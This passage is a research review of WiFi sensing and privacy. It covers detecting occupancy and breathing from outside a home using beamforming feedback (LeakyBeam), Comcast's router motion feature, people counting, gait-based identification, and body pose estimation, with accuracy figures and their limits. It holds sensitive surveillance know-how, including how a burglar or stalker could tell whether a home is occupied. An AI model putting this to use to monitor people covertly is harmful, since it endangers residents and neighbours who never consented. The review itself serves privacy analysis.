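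### Compromised devices and network owners

An attacker who takes over a device inside a home no longer has to measure CSI through an outside wall, but the device needs a suitable chip, and the 6% figure suggests that few will have one. Being indoors improves BFI measurements very little, because the reports reach the street intact. The main advantage for BFI is that the attacker can collect the reports from another city. Todt and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it, since their experiment used equipment they had installed themselves.

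The owner of a network can choose the equipment, decide where it goes and record the room when it is empty. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used two access points, one with its antennas in a horizontal row to measure direction from side to side, and the other with its antennas in a vertical row to measure direction up and down. They also spaced the antennas unevenly, which gives more distinct distances between pairs of antennas and helps software separate reflections from different directions. A passive receiver collected the reports, so in principle a neighbour could have recorded them too. But an ordinary home is unlikely to have access points arranged like this, so the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' pose estimates is poor evidence of what an outsider could achieve there.

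Some WiFi equipment is sold with sensing built in. Huawei offers CSI sensing on some of its WiFi 7 access points and suggests using it to detect intruders in warehouses and research sites. The system recognises people entering or leaving a room and doors or windows opening. The network's owner, who may be an employer, agrees to the sensing in such a building, but the people it detects include everyone who works there.

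Equipment of this kind may become more common. In 2025 the IEEE published 802.11bf, an amendment that formally adds sensing to the WiFi standards, as Tom's Hardware reported. Devices that implement it should be able to provide sensing measurements without modified firmware. Todt and colleagues object that the amendment contains no privacy protections.

### Motion sensing as a commercial service

A manufacturer can add sensing through a software update, without waiting for researchers to modify a chip's firmware. *Scaling WiFi Sensing to Millions of Commodity Devices for Ubiquitous Home Monitoring* (2025) apparently describes the large router deployment mentioned earlier, which also runs on 100 million smart bulbs. Bulbs are convenient sensors because they stay in one place. The paper also lists problems that laboratory studies often avoid: pets cause false alarms, cheap and varied chips give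 inconsistent CSI, and several people moving at once are hard to tell apart. The devices also have little computing power.

Comcast brought motion sensing to its American customers on 18 August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Stan (2026), in *Comcast turns millions of routers into motion detectors*, puts the number of routers involved in the tens of millions. Customers have to turn the feature on, so this figure counts the routers that could run it rather than those that do. The feature costs nothing extra and works on Comcast's XB7 and newer routers, according to TechSpot's *Comcast is turning your WiFi router into a basic home security system* (2026).

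The feature, called WiFi Motion, detects changes in the signal between the router and other WiFi devices in the home. According to Comcast's support page for the early-access version, customers could choose up to three of these devices, preferably ones that stay still and are always on. At the highest sensitivity, it may detect a waving hand. Customers can exclude pets under about 40 pounds, but Comcast warns that this may also exclude small children. Excluding pets removes their movements from notifications and the event history, though the live view still shows them.

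Comcast recommends lower sensitivity for customers who share walls with neighbours, especially if their devices are close to those walls. This suggests the system can detect movement next door. A customer's motion history could therefore include the movements of a neighbour who never agreed to be monitored and may not even use Comcast.

The company says it does not monitor the motion or the notifications, but TechRadar's *These Wi-Fi routers can help detect motion in your home* reports that it does store motion data. *Xfinity's new WiFi Motion feature turns your router into a police informant* (Radauskas, 2026) describes this data as a timestamped record of a household's movements. The disclosure clause described earlier covers this record, and the early-access support page set no limit on how long the company keeps it.

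The feature is off by default, which protects customers who never turn it on, but the company that controls the router's software sets this default. Customers cannot easily check what that software measures. Comcast plans to add capabilities to the wider home-protection service in 2027, but has not announced that these will include more detailed sensing.

### The barriers that remain

Most of the technical barriers to detecting whether a house is occupied are gone. An ordinary laptop can record BFI, and Xiao and colleagues designed their method to work without calibration because a burglar cannot rearrange the devices in a victim's home or collect training data there.

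A listener needs a receiver near each home they want to monitor, so watching one neighbour is far easier than watching a city. An attacker who has compromised many devices could use those as receivers, and an internet provider already has a router in each customer's home.

Identifying people also requires labeled recordings. Todt and colleagues assume that an observer whose receiver is always in range learns only occasionally who is present. An internet provider may get such labels more easily. Comcast's app lets families create profiles and group devices by person, so the company may know whose phone is connected while someone moves around the house. Comcast says WiFi Motion does not identify individuals, and there is no evidence that it combines motion data with these device profiles. Company policy and the law would be greater obstacles to doing so than a shortage of labels.

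Pose estimation is harder for all four collectors because the training labels usually come from a camera, and a stranger who could put a camera in the room would have little need for WiFi. Without a camera, the stranger would have to use a model trained elsewhere, which might not work in a home where it had never been tested.

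## Detecting presence and breathing from outside a building

The easiest thing to learn from a radio signal is whether anyone is home, and that is enough for some crimes. A stalker may want to know when someone is in, while a burglar usually wants the house empty. Xiao and colleagues cite a figure that 86% of burglars try to avoid meeting the occupants. Their study, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2025, tested whether a stranger outside could use BFI to tell if anyone was home, with a method they call LeakyBeam.

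### How LeakyBeam works

A wall spoils a direct CSI measurement because it weakens a person's small effect on the signal while the receiver's own noise stays the same. But BFI is sent as digital data, so a receiver that can still tell the ones from the zeros recovers the same numbers as the access point.

LeakyBeam first uses the product H†H to cancel each packet's random phase. It then subtracts the average over time and combines the subcarriers into the pattern of variation they share most strongly.

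To find a moving person, the software measures how much the signal's amplitude varies over about a second. Walking across a room or opening a door raises this variation far above normal. A person sitting still hardly affects the amplitude, but their breathing shifts the phase. Fourier transforms of successive stretches of the recording show breathing as energy concentrated around one low frequency, while in an empty room the energy spreads over many frequencies. Unless the software cancels the random phase first, the researchers' plots for slow breathing, moderate breathing and no breathing look alike.

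The software reports a home as occupied if it detects either movement or breathing. People move and breathe wherever they are, so neither test needs training in the target home. The breathing threshold was the same everywhere. The movement threshold depends on the typical variation in a long series of reference measurements, which don't need to be labeled.

### Results of the tests

The main test covered eight access points from six brands. The researchers put the reporting device in three places in each of three environments, for nine layouts. For each combination of access point and layout, they made 54 recordings of 30 seconds: 18 with nobody present, 18 with a moving person and 18 with a still one. This came to 32 hours and 1.1 million packets, and further experiments brought the total to about 49 hours and 1.6 million packets. The eight volunteers knew that the researchers would try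 to infer whether they were present, but not how.

LeakyBeam correctly identified 82.7% of the occupied recordings and 96.7% of the empty ones. The movement test alone identified 57.9% and 99.7%, so adding the breathing test found many people whom the movement test had missed but caused a few more false alarms. Half of the occupied recordings contained a still person, so if LeakyBeam detected everyone who moved, it detected only about 65% of those who stayed still.

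The paper's abstract gives these figures for a distance of 20 m, but the plans of the nine layouts appear to put the receiver only a few metres from the building. In a separate experiment that used one access point and varied the distance, balanced accuracy at 20 m was about 88.3%, close to the main test's 89.7%, and the receiver still captured 76% of the reports through a concrete wall. At 25 m it failed to capture the reports and accuracy dropped sharply. The researchers used a laptop with no external antenna and expect a better antenna to extend the range.

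An existing CSI method, run on the same laptop, had a balanced accuracy of 68.3% directly outside the wall and about 50%, no better than guessing, at 5 m. Part of the gap with LeakyBeam comes from the method, which looks only for movement and cannot find a still person. But LeakyBeam's movement test alone had a balanced accuracy of 78.8% in the main test, so the wall and the distance probably explain most of the gap. When people walked near the receiver, the CSI method recognised only 50.2% of empty recordings, compared with 93.3% for LeakyBeam.

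Conditions inside the home affected the results too:

- **Distance from the reporting device.** LeakyBeam could detect walking up to 7 m from the device. It detected a seated person 86.7% of the time at 4 m. Someone sitting upstairs, far from any reporting device, could therefore go unnoticed.
- **Type of device.** Accuracy averaged 91.4% across ten phones, laptops and other devices. It was lowest, at 80.8%, for a smart speaker with a single antenna.
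- **Network use.** Even when the reporting device was idle, seven of the eight access points collected more than four reports a second, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 88%. The eighth collected only 1.3 a second in light or moderate traffic.
- **Listening time.** Twenty seconds was enough for an accuracy above 92%.

### How often an "empty" verdict is right

A burglar needs to know how often LeakyBeam is right when it reports a home as empty, which depends on how often the home is empty. If the home is empty in 400 of 1,000 recordings, LeakyBeam would correctly report about 387 of those as empty, but it would also report about 104 of the 600 occupied ones as empty. About 79% of its "empty" reports (387 of 491) would be right.

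In general, if e is the share of time the home is empty, the chance that an "empty" verdict is right is

0.967e / (0.967e + 0.173(1 − e)).

The table applies this to other values of e. The third column assumes that everyone at home keeps still and that LeakyBeam detects 65% of still people, as estimated above.

| Share of time the home is empty | "Empty" is right | "Empty" is right if occupants keep still | "Occupied" is right |
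| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 38% | 24% | over 99% |
| 20% | 58% | 41% | 99% |
| 40% | 79% | 65% | 97% |
| 60% | 89% | 81% | 94% |
| 80% | 96% | 92% | 86% |

The relevant share is the one at the hour when the burglar listens. At three in the morning, most homes are occupied and most occupants are still, so an "empty" verdict would usually be wrong. On a weekday morning it would often be right, but a burglar who knew the household's routine would already expect the home to be empty. The verdict is most informative when the listener has little idea whether anyone is in. A stalker who wants to find someone at home can rely on the method more, because an "occupied" verdict is right 97% of the time in the 40% example.

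Listening again probably helps less than it would if the errors were independent, because a person asleep far from the reporting device is likely to be missed both times. With independent errors, two "empty" verdicts in a row would be right about 95% of the time in the same example.

The method assumes that reporting devices stay still, but a phone that someone carries around causes few errors, because its movement usually means that a person is there anyway. A robot vacuum cleaner, however, can make an empty home look occupied. A dog may too, since it also moves and breathes. Such errors would tend to keep burglars away, though they would mislead a stalker.

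The researchers also tried to follow a person from room to room. In a ten-minute trial in a two-storey building with one device in each of five rooms, they estimated the person's location from the devices' reports. The method requires knowing where each device is. They present it as a feasibility study and also propose a defence that scrambles the feedback.

### Other ways to tell whether someone is at home

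CSI can sometimes detect people through walls, although the CSI method failed at 5 m. *Through-Wall Detection using Software-Defined Radio based on adaptive Principal Component Analysis* (Naotunna, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured CSI from ordinary WiFi traffic in a company's offices, without controlling the routers. A volunteer repeatedly walked through the direct line between a router and the receiver. The software detected two crossings in one trial and four in another without false detections, and it also detected crossings when the router was in a separate office. The paper shows only a few selected trials and gives no overall accuracy. Crossing the direct line also disturbs the signal strongly, and an outsider cannot count on a resident doing that.

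Plain signal strength can sometimes reveal presence as well. *Cross-Domain Inference for Human Localization* found that a model trained on CSI could detect presence and movement from signal-strength readings. The readings came from a laboratory set up much like the one where the CSI was recorded, which is an easier test than an unfamiliar home.

A neighbour may be able to tell when people are home from their wireless traffic alone, without sensing their bodies. For *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2026), Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues recorded the wireless traffic of a five-room apartment for three weeks, with the residents' consent. They used cheap equipment and simple scripts, with no machine learning. The contents of the traffic were encrypted, but the researchers could still see which devices were sending, how much they sent and how strong their signals were. Because the phone and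 laptop went quiet together on the same weekday mornings, the researchers inferred that the resident was out at those times. They also inferred sleeping hours, and noticed two overnight guests when two unknown phones joined the network.

This test was easier than spying from next door. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025), a longer account of the work, notes that the receivers were behind a wall but in the same apartment. The researchers also kept all the WiFi traffic on one channel and recorded the smart devices while the household was installing them, when some sent identifying details unencrypted. Traffic analysis detects devices rather than people, so it can miss a child without a phone, or locate someone wrongly if they leave their phone in another room. BFI can reveal a person who carries no device. But if a household keeps its phones close, a neighbour may learn just as much about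 its daily routines from traffic analysis, which is simpler.

### Counting people

Counting people is harder than detecting presence, and none of the studies below put a receiver outside a stranger's home. One of them, *Fast and Robust Stationary Crowd Counting with Commodity WiFi* (Torun, Parsay and Mostofi, 2025), needed no radio training data. It used a pair of laptops to count seated people from their fidgeting.

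Their method uses the bandwidth of the signal's fluctuations, meaning the range of frequencies they contain, which depends on the fastest-moving body part in the room. Suppose one person's fidgets stay below a certain bandwidth 90% of the time. If people fidget independently, five people all stay below it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and 13 people only 25% of the time (0.9¹³). The software can therefore estimate the number of people from how often high bandwidths occur. The researchers worked out how one person fidgets from public online videos of people sitting.

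In 42 experiments in a conference room and an office, with up to 13 people, the count was wrong by 1.04 people on average and took about 51 seconds to settle. An error of one person matters more in a flat for two than in a full meeting room. The software also filters out movements that don't look like fidgeting, such as someone walking past.

Models score higher when tested in the room where they were trained. Bersan, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *WiFi-Based People Counting Using Beam-Steerable Antennas*, counted up to eight people in a 340-square-metre test house, using an access point that can switch each antenna between two beam patterns. With eight people present, the weakest combination of one device and one pattern was 66% accurate. Combining four devices and both patterns raised this to 98%. The researchers trained and tested their models in the same area of the same house,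 which was free of outside radio interference, so the result does not show how well the system would count people elsewhere. *FuseFi* also includes people counting, and states that it was not tested across different rooms or layouts.

### Detecting and measuring breathing

LeakyBeam only needs to detect whether somebody is breathing. The best scores for that task are in *CSI-Bench* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset recorded with commercial devices in real homes. Most of the models could tell a sleeping person from an empty room in 98 to 99% of ten-second samples. But the recordings came from three people in three homes, and the models were tested for breathing only in the homes they were trained on.

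Another task in the dataset does test models in a new home. Models that estimated which of four distances a person was from a device were 86% accurate in familiar homes and 30% accurate in a new one, where guessing would give 25%. Breathing detection may transfer better because breathing has a similar rhythm everywhere. LeakyBeam's results support this, but the 98% figure does not establish it. Models also scored 98 to 99% at telling people, pets, robots and fans apart, but this does not establish that they would do as well in new homes. If they did, they could help solve the robot-vacuum problem.

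Measuring breathing rate requires a cleaner signal. Tang, Ge and Ho (2026), in *A Subcarrier-Aware Approach for Robust Respiratory Monitoring with Commodity Wi-Fi*, select the subcarriers that respond most to breathing and report 97% accuracy in estimating the rate. When people paused their breathing, the average error was 1.6 breaths a minute. The method is meant for healthcare at home, where a patient can agree to a suitable arrangement of devices.

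Hardware can limit breathing monitoring even when the patient is willing. *High-Fidelity and Location-Robust Respiratory Waveform Monitoring with Single-Antenna WiFi* (2026) describes the practical use of existing methods as "severely constrained", partly because many cheap devices have only one antenna. These devices cannot cancel the random phase by comparing two antennas, so the paper's method instead tracks how the amplitude rises and falls across subcarriers. BFI avoids this problem because it describes several antennas at the access point. Zhang and colleagues list several systems that use BFI to monitor breathing, including one that monitors several people at once with handheld devices.

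## Recognising people by their effect on WiFi

People disturb radio signals differently depending on their build, stride and walking speed. In October 2025, Todt and colleagues presented BFId, the first system to identify people from BFI. It picked the right person out of 161 in 99.5% of test recordings. When Todt, Dissert and colleagues (2026) tested the same system in *MultiGait* on recordings from a different visit to the laboratory, it did hardly better than guessing.

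### The BFId experiment

In November 2024, Todt and colleagues recorded 197 people, recruited through a student panel, with an average age of 23. Each volunteer walked back and forth along the same line 20 times at a normal pace and ten times in each of four other ways: hurrying, wearing a backpack, carrying a crate of bottles and passing through a turnstile. Each length of the line counts as one recording, so each person supplied about 40 normal walks. Because of technical faults, usable BFI came from only 161 people and usable CSI from 170. The 99.5% figure therefore does not cover all 197 people, although the paper's abstract gives no other number of participants.

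Antennas were placed at four positions. The direct path between position 1 and the access point ran parallel to the walking line, so nobody crossed it. Volunteers crossed the direct path between position 3 and the access point at a right angle. Position 2 was in the same place as position 3 but 2.1 m above the floor, and position 4 was in the next room.

The researchers kept the network plain to find out what an observer with no knowledge of signal processing could achieve. They only put the measurements on a common scale and added to each one the time since the previous measurement. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network that goes through a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary of what came before. It can handle walks of any length, so it can still use a person's speed as a clue. The last layer, a softmax, divides a total probability of 100% among the people in the training data,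 and the system picks the person with the largest share.

The researchers used 80% of the walks for training and 20% for testing, and repeated the experiment five times with different splits. A fifth of the normal BFI walks is about 1,260, so an accuracy of 99.5% means about six mistakes. Guessing would be right 0.6% of the time. But the splits were random, and each person's training and test walks came from a single visit of about an hour, in the same room and the same clothes.

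### BFI compared with CSI

| Test | BFI | CSI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal walks, 80% of them for training | 99.5% | 82.4% |
| Normal walks, 20% of them for training | Over 90% | 28% |
| Trained on normal walks, tested with a backpack or crate | Still reliable | 50 to 60% |
| Trained on normal walks, tested on hurrying or the turnstile | Somewhat lower | About 10% |
| Trained at position 1, tested at another position | Under 5% | Under 5% |
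| Trained at position 3, tested at position 2 | Just over 25% | Under 5% |

(The text of the paper gives the first CSI figure as 82.4%, but a table in the same paper has 84.3%.)

Todt and colleagues had expected CSI to do better, since BFI is a compressed version of it and arrives far less often. They suggest that the compression may remove noise that the network would otherwise have to learn to ignore. The packet that the access point sends to request feedback also contains a separate training signal for each data stream, so it may capture more spatial detail than an ordinary packet. Each BFI report in the experiment held 740 numbers (ten angles for each of 74 groups of frequencies), while each CSI reading held only 212 (the strength and phase of 53 subcarriers at two antennas).

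The neural network, an LSTM, may also have reduced the accuracy with CSI. LSTMs tend to lose information from the start of a long sequence, and a typical walk produced 1,241 CSI readings, compared with about 40 BFI reports. When the researchers discarded half of the CSI readings, accuracy rose slightly. CSI also needed more training examples, as the second row of the table shows. With BFI, eight walks per person were enough for an accuracy above 90%.

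CSI can identify people about as accurately as BFI when the network is designed for it. LW-WiID, an older method that turns the readings into a graph of energy by frequency, did better than BFId's network on the same CSI recordings. In the single-visit tests in *MultiGait*, LW-WiID was 97.9 to 99.6% accurate with CSI, depending on the position, while BFId was 97.2 to 99.3% accurate with BFI. BFI therefore doesn't seem to contain more information about identity than CSI, but it is easier to exploit because an observer can use a simple network and an ordinary WiFi card.

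### Earlier studies and the size of the group

Most earlier studies of identification by CSI were small. Of the 24 that Todt and colleagues list, half had 14 participants or fewer, and only three had 50 or more. The largest, CrossSense, was 80% accurate among 100 people. *Deep CSI Learning for Gait Biometric Sensing and Recognition* (2019) reported 97.1% accuracy among 30 people. *Beyond Sub-6 GHz* (Bhat, Karnaukh and colleagues, 2025) reached 91.2% among 20 people with WiFi at millimetre wavelengths, after subtracting the background.

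Some methods do well only in small groups. FreeSense (2016) originally scored 88.9% among six people. Todt and colleagues got 69.1% when they tried it on groups of six from their own data, and much less with larger groups. In *MultiGait*, which has 199 participants, FreeSense was right in 19 to 35% of cases, but LW-WiID remained nearly perfect with the same 199 people. So WiFi identification can work in a group of 200, as long as the training and test recordings come from the same visit.

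### Recognition from a different position

According to its abstract, BFId identifies people "across different walking styles and perspectives". A network trained only on normal walks could recognise people who were hurrying or carrying something. The claim holds for perspectives only in a weaker sense. The network worked at each of the four positions when the researchers trained and tested it there, but when they trained it at position 1 and tested it at the others, it was right less than 5% of the time.

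Todt and colleagues had predicted this failure. The network's input doesn't measure a person's gait directly, only how the person disturbs a particular set of paths between the access point and one device. From another position, the waves meet the body at a different angle and bounce off different walls, so the same walk leaves a different pattern. Positions 2 and 3 differed only in height, which may be why recognition still partly worked between them.

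An observer would therefore need training recordings for each reporting device they used. One receiver can collect these for every device in range, so this is not a major obstacle in a single café. But a neural network trained in one café would probably not recognise the same customer in another, and it might stop working if the owner moved the reporting device.

Identification also depends on the walker's route. In BFId everyone walked along the same line. In *XGait*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 27 people walk along various paths in a laboratory, a home and a meeting room, and recorded CSI with three receivers. In the home, where 19 people took part, identification was nearly perfect when the data were split at random into training and test sets. When the researchers tested a network on a path missing from its training data, accuracy fell to 38.9%. This is still well above the 5%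 expected from guessing, but the network tended to mistake several people for the same one or two participants. Ultrasound from a loudspeaker, recorded by three microphones, gave 64% on the same test.

### Recognition on another day

Each person in BFId walked on only one visit, so the network could have learned to recognise the visit's background instead of the person. Todt and colleagues tested for this by running the trained network on 45-second recordings of the empty room, made before each volunteer walked. If the network had learned the background, it should often have named the volunteer who came just before or just after the recording. Its two most likely names included a match in only 2.34% of cases. If either volunteer counts as a match, two names picked at random from 161 would include one about 2.5% of the time.

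This rules out only the simplest kind of error, in which the background alone gives the answer. The network was trained only on walking people, so its answers for an empty room may reveal little about what it relies on when somebody is there. It could also have used something that changes from visit to visit but shows up only when the person walks, such as their shoes or the fabric of their trousers. The experiments with other walking styles don't settle the matter, because a volunteer who picked up a crate was still on the same visit. The tests with less training data in the paper's appendix don't settle it either, because they changed the proportions of the split but not where the recordings came from.

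The paper left long-term robustness to future work, and *MultiGait* tests it. The researchers recorded 199 people in November 2024 and invited them back in February and March 2025, when 64 came to at least one more session. They tested each system on the second session and trained it only on the others. BFId's accuracy with BFI fell to between 0.7% and 1.2%, depending on the position, and none of the four CSI systems exceeded 2.1%. Guessing among 199 people would give about 0.5%.

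The volunteers were still recognisable across sessions from recordings of the same walks by cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The best system was 78% accurate with lidar and 77% with depth cameras. Todt and colleagues suspect that the type of network explains the WiFi result. A softmax classifier learns which label goes with which data, and nothing in its training makes it separate the person from the session. Most of the camera systems instead learn to compare recordings with one another. But the researchers also think WiFi measurements may not contain a stable enough trace of the person. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, since both the people and the room may have changed between sessions.

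Another result from *MultiGait* casts doubt on whether the network had learned much about bodies in general. When Todt and colleagues trained it to infer gender from BFI, its balanced accuracy was between 44% and 60%, where chance is 50%. With CSI it was between 56% and 79%. This is only weak evidence, because they had not tuned the network for this task.

A study by another group contains a similar hint. In *ARGUS*, Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues (2026) identified people from an existing set of CSI recordings of 154 participants, who mostly stood, sat or lay still about a metre from the devices. *Transformer-Based Person Identification via Wi-Fi CSI Amplitude and Phase Perturbations* (2025) had described identification without movement as "largely unexplored". The system was 78.9% accurate with six seconds of data and 84.9% accurate with a minute. When it was wrong about a six-second sample,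 it named a participant with a neighbouring number 62% of the time, compared with about 1.3% expected by chance. If the numbers follow the order of recording, the system was confusing people recorded one after the other. Bhatia and colleagues mention this possibility, but also that neighbouring participants may have resembled each other.

Some tests across days have gone better. Xu and colleagues recorded six people on several days during one week, in whatever they were wearing. A network trained on earlier recordings kept what they call reasonable accuracy, though WiFi did much worse than ultrasound, which they attribute to the way different fabrics absorb and scatter radio waves. This test was far easier than *MultiGait*, with six people instead of 199 and a few days between recordings instead of weeks or months.

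The protest example is hard to support with this evidence. It requires the state to record someone on one day and recognise them on another, and the one system built for BFI could not do that even in the laboratory where it was developed. *MultiGait* comes from the same group as BFId, which makes the negative result more credible, since the researchers had good reason to want their own system to work. However, they trained it on at most two sessions per person. An observer who spends months near the same café could label recordings from dozens of days whenever the target carries a phone, and a network trained on that many days might learn what stays the same, though none of these studies tested this.

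### Recognition in a new room

The systems fail almost completely in a new room. *XGait* recorded ten of its participants in all three locations. Networks trained in one location did little better than guessing in another, but improved sharply once the researchers also trained them on 2% of the recordings from the new location.

Bhatia and colleagues found much the same with WiMANS, a public dataset in which up to five of six known people are in a room together. A recording counts as correct only if the system correctly determines which of the six are present. In familiar rooms, the system got 95% of recordings right. When the researchers trained it in two rooms and tested it in the third, it got 14 to 28% right. Adding 15 recordings from the third room to the training data raised this to 31 to 36%, and adding 376 raised it to 82 to 93%.

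These results mean that following someone around a city by WiFi would take a lot of work. The observer would need labelled recordings of the target from every place where the system had to recognise them. An observer who already knows that the target visits those places also gains less from the WiFi. A householder who wants a system to tell family members apart can provide the recordings in an afternoon, though *MultiGait* suggests that they might have to do so again later.

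The participants in BFId and *MultiGait* also walked alone. Custance and colleagues attribute their low accuracy on groups more to cheap sensors than to the choice of algorithm, because the sensors don't record enough detail, or from enough angles, to tell the members of a dense group apart.

It is unclear how the results would carry over to the general public. Todt and colleagues asked their volunteers not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels, so that their gait would be easy to record. This may have made identification easier than it would be on the street. But it also made the volunteers more alike, as did their similar ages, which would make identification harder.

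### Strangers and false matches

All the accuracy figures so far come from closed-set identification, in which the system gives even a stranger a name from the list, sometimes with a high probability. Todt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test how BFId handles people outside its training data. The 0.5% error rate measures only how often the system confuses one known person with another, not how often it would mistake a passer-by for one of them.

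Open-set identification needs a second measure, the false match rate, which is the share of strangers whom the system wrongly takes for a particular person. No study has measured this rate for BFId, but suppose it is 0.5% and the observer is looking for one person. If 10,000 strangers walk past, the system reports 50 of them as the target. If the target also walks past once and the system recognises them, only one of the 51 alerts is correct, or about 2%. A state looking for 100 people would get about 5,000 false matches from the same crowd.

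The false match rate would have to fall to 0.01% to bring the 50 false matches down to one. The observer can lower it by accepting only very confident matches, but the system then misses the real target more often. Waiting for a second match also helps. Only about one stranger in 40,000 would match twice if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because someone who happens to walk like the target will still walk that way the next morning.

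Bhatia and colleagues did test their system on strangers. They removed 31 of the 154 participants from the training data and checked whether the system was less confident about them than about the people it was trained on. The AUC was about 0.75, where random guessing gives 0.5. They advise against using the system for covert identification, or to decide who someone is without a separate check. They consider it more suitable for drawing up a shortlist, since the right person was among its top five matches 99% of the time when it had a minute of data. That figure also assumes that the person is one the system was trained on.

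Re-identification does not need a fixed list of people. The system decides whether two recordings show the same person, without needing to know who that person is. It usually turns each recording into a list of numbers, called a signature, and measures how similar the two signatures are. The observer can add a new person by storing one recording, without retraining the network, and can reject a stranger whose signature resembles none of the stored ones. This approach is closest to the threat that Todt and colleagues describe, and *MultiGait* recommends trying it next for BFI and CSI.

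Avola, Emam and colleagues (2025), in *WhoFi*, built a system of this type for CSI. For 95.5% of the test recordings, the most similar stored recording belonged to the same person. They call the approach privacy-preserving, and write that each person's WiFi signature is unique because the signal interacts with bones and organs as well as the body's surface.

The experiment is too small to support this. It used an existing dataset of 14 people, each of whom took 60 short walks wearing a T-shirt, a coat, or a coat and a backpack. The dataset is already split into 546 training and 294 test recordings, which works out at 39 and 21 per person, so the same 14 people were almost certainly in both parts. A proper test of re-identification would use people who were not in the training data. It would also have to separate the effect of bones and organs from that of outline and gait, which were present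 in every recording.

False matches are much less of a problem in a small place. If only ten strangers visit a flat in a month, a false match rate of 0.5% produces about one false match every 20 months. An observer watching that flat may need to distinguish only two or three residents, and can often tell from the time of day which of them is likely to be home. The observer's main difficulty is getting a network to recognise the residents from one day to the next.

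## Estimating body pose from WiFi

A pose estimate can show whether someone is standing, bending or reaching for something, whoever they are. When one person is present in a room used for training, the best recent model places their joints an average of about 8 cm from the true positions. In new rooms, the average errors of recent models range from about 24 to 43 cm.

### DensePose From WiFi and its successors

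Two early systems came from Carnegie Mellon University. In 2019, *Person-in-WiFi* used three transmitting and three receiving antennas to outline people's bodies and find their joints in a flat image. *DensePose From WiFi* (Geng, Huang and De la Torre, 2023) reused the earlier system's recordings for the harder task of estimating which of 24 regions of the body's surface would appear at each point of a camera image.

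Each CSI reading summarises the whole scene, so no part of the reading corresponds to a particular place. The software therefore first turns the readings into an artificial image, then detects people in it with a network adapted from image recognition. Vision software produced the training labels from video of the same scenes. The WiFi network also learned to imitate the internal features of a teacher network trained on the video.

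The recordings last about three and a half hours and show eight people in 16 arrangements of antennas and furniture (six in an office and ten in a classroom). Average precision measures how well the boxes a system draws around people match the correct ones, up to a maximum of 100. In the paper's tables, WiFi scored 43.5 and a camera-based network 84.7, although the abstract calls the WiFi results comparable to those of image-based methods. The comparison favours the camera, because its network closely resembles the one that produced the labels. The test was also easy for both, because splitting the video frames at random put nearly every test frame a twentieth of a second from a training frame.

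When Geng and colleagues tested on a classroom layout that they had left out of the training data, the WiFi score fell to 27.3 and the camera score to 60.6. This tested a new layout more than a new room, because the training data still included other classroom layouts. The WiFi network also tended to get body parts wrong in poses that were rare in training, and it performed poorly with three or more people.

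Most later work estimates joints in three dimensions. WiPose did this for one person in 2020, and *Person-in-WiFi 3D* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented the first system to do it for several people at once. A journal version (2026) also reconstructs body surfaces. *KOALA* (2026) is designed to predict the next poses as well as the current one, and *WiSPER* (2026) refines the estimates for several people in a second stage.

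### The two main public datasets

Researchers mostly compare their models on two datasets. *MM-Fi* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) contains WiFi, radar, camera and lidar data recorded together. Yan and colleagues published the other with their system.

| | MM-Fi | Person-in-WiFi 3D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Places | Four rooms | An office, a classroom and a corridor |
| People | 40, one at a time | Seven, up to three at a time |
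| Actions | 14 everyday movements and 13 rehabilitation exercises | Eight, including walking, stretching and sitting down |
| WiFi equipment | One transmitting and three receiving antennas | One transmitter and three receivers with three antennas each |
| Labels | 17 joints, from two infrared cameras | 14 joints, from a Kinect depth camera |
| Size | About 320,000 frames | About 98,000 frames |

MM-Fi has more people and rooms, but its volunteers all faced the same way, 3 m from the sensors and 75 cm from the WiFi transmitter. According to *RePos*, their positions typically varied by no more than about 7 cm. The dataset can therefore be used to test how well a model works in a new room, but not whether it can track someone moving around a room.

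In Person-in-WiFi 3D, people move around spaces of roughly 4 by 3.5 m. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the Kinect labels limits the method's accuracy. They also consider new places difficult because the transmitter and receivers are arranged differently in each one.

### From CSI to a skeleton

*WiFi-JEPA* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, a model of the same name tested on Person-in-WiFi 3D. The model's input covers about a twentieth of a second, during which each of the nine links between the transmitter and a receiving antenna supplies 20 readings. Each reading holds 60 numbers, the strength and phase of 30 subcarriers. The software first removes some of the random error from the phase.

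The encoder is a transformer, a network that compares every item in its input with every other. It turns each of the 180 readings into a list of 512 numbers that also reflects the readings from the other links. Older methods flattened the readings into a single image, which put unrelated antennas side by side. Keeping time and antenna link separate reduced the average error from 111.9 to 97.1 mm.

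The decoder starts with a set of candidate people and uses the encoded readings to estimate three-dimensional coordinates for 14 joints on each one. During training, the software matches each real person to the candidate that fits best and adjusts the network to reduce the remaining error. The network doesn't have to separate the signal by person first.

Before training with labels, the encoder learns from unlabeled CSI. The software hides five of the nine links, and the encoder learns to predict their encoded form from the other four. Kim and colleagues avoided predicting the raw values because these contain quirks of the hardware. Half of the unlabeled data came from a simulation of spheres, cubes and other simple shapes bouncing around rooms. Pretraining on the real and simulated data together lowered the error from 102.4 to 93.5 mm, while using simulated human figures instead of shapes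 made the final model worse than no pretraining. Anyone could generate the simulated data without recording people, but the last stage of training still needs poses labeled by a camera.

### Results in familiar and new rooms

In familiar rooms, WiFi-JEPA has an average joint error (MPJPE) of 76.8 mm with one person present, 96.0 mm with two and 110.7 mm with three. The paper also gives a "multi-person" error of 93.5 mm, which is the average over all test frames, including those with one person. Weighting the three figures by their number of frames confirms this.

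Kim and colleagues then trained the model in two of the places and tested it in the third, which they also left out of pretraining. The error was 248.4 mm in the office, 296.0 mm in the corridor and 428.2 mm in the classroom, an average of 324.2 mm. That is about half the error of Yan and colleagues' original system on the same test, but more than three times WiFi-JEPA's error in familiar rooms. Training on 10% of the new room's labeled data as well reduced the error to 171.3 mm. If the three places contributed equally, that 10% is about 3,000 frames, and a camera had to record the correct pose for each.

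*C-MambaPose*, a smaller model that keeps the signal's phase throughout processing, shows the same pattern on MM-Fi. Its error on everyday movements was 165.1 mm on a random split, 211.5 mm with new people and 298.5 mm in a new room.

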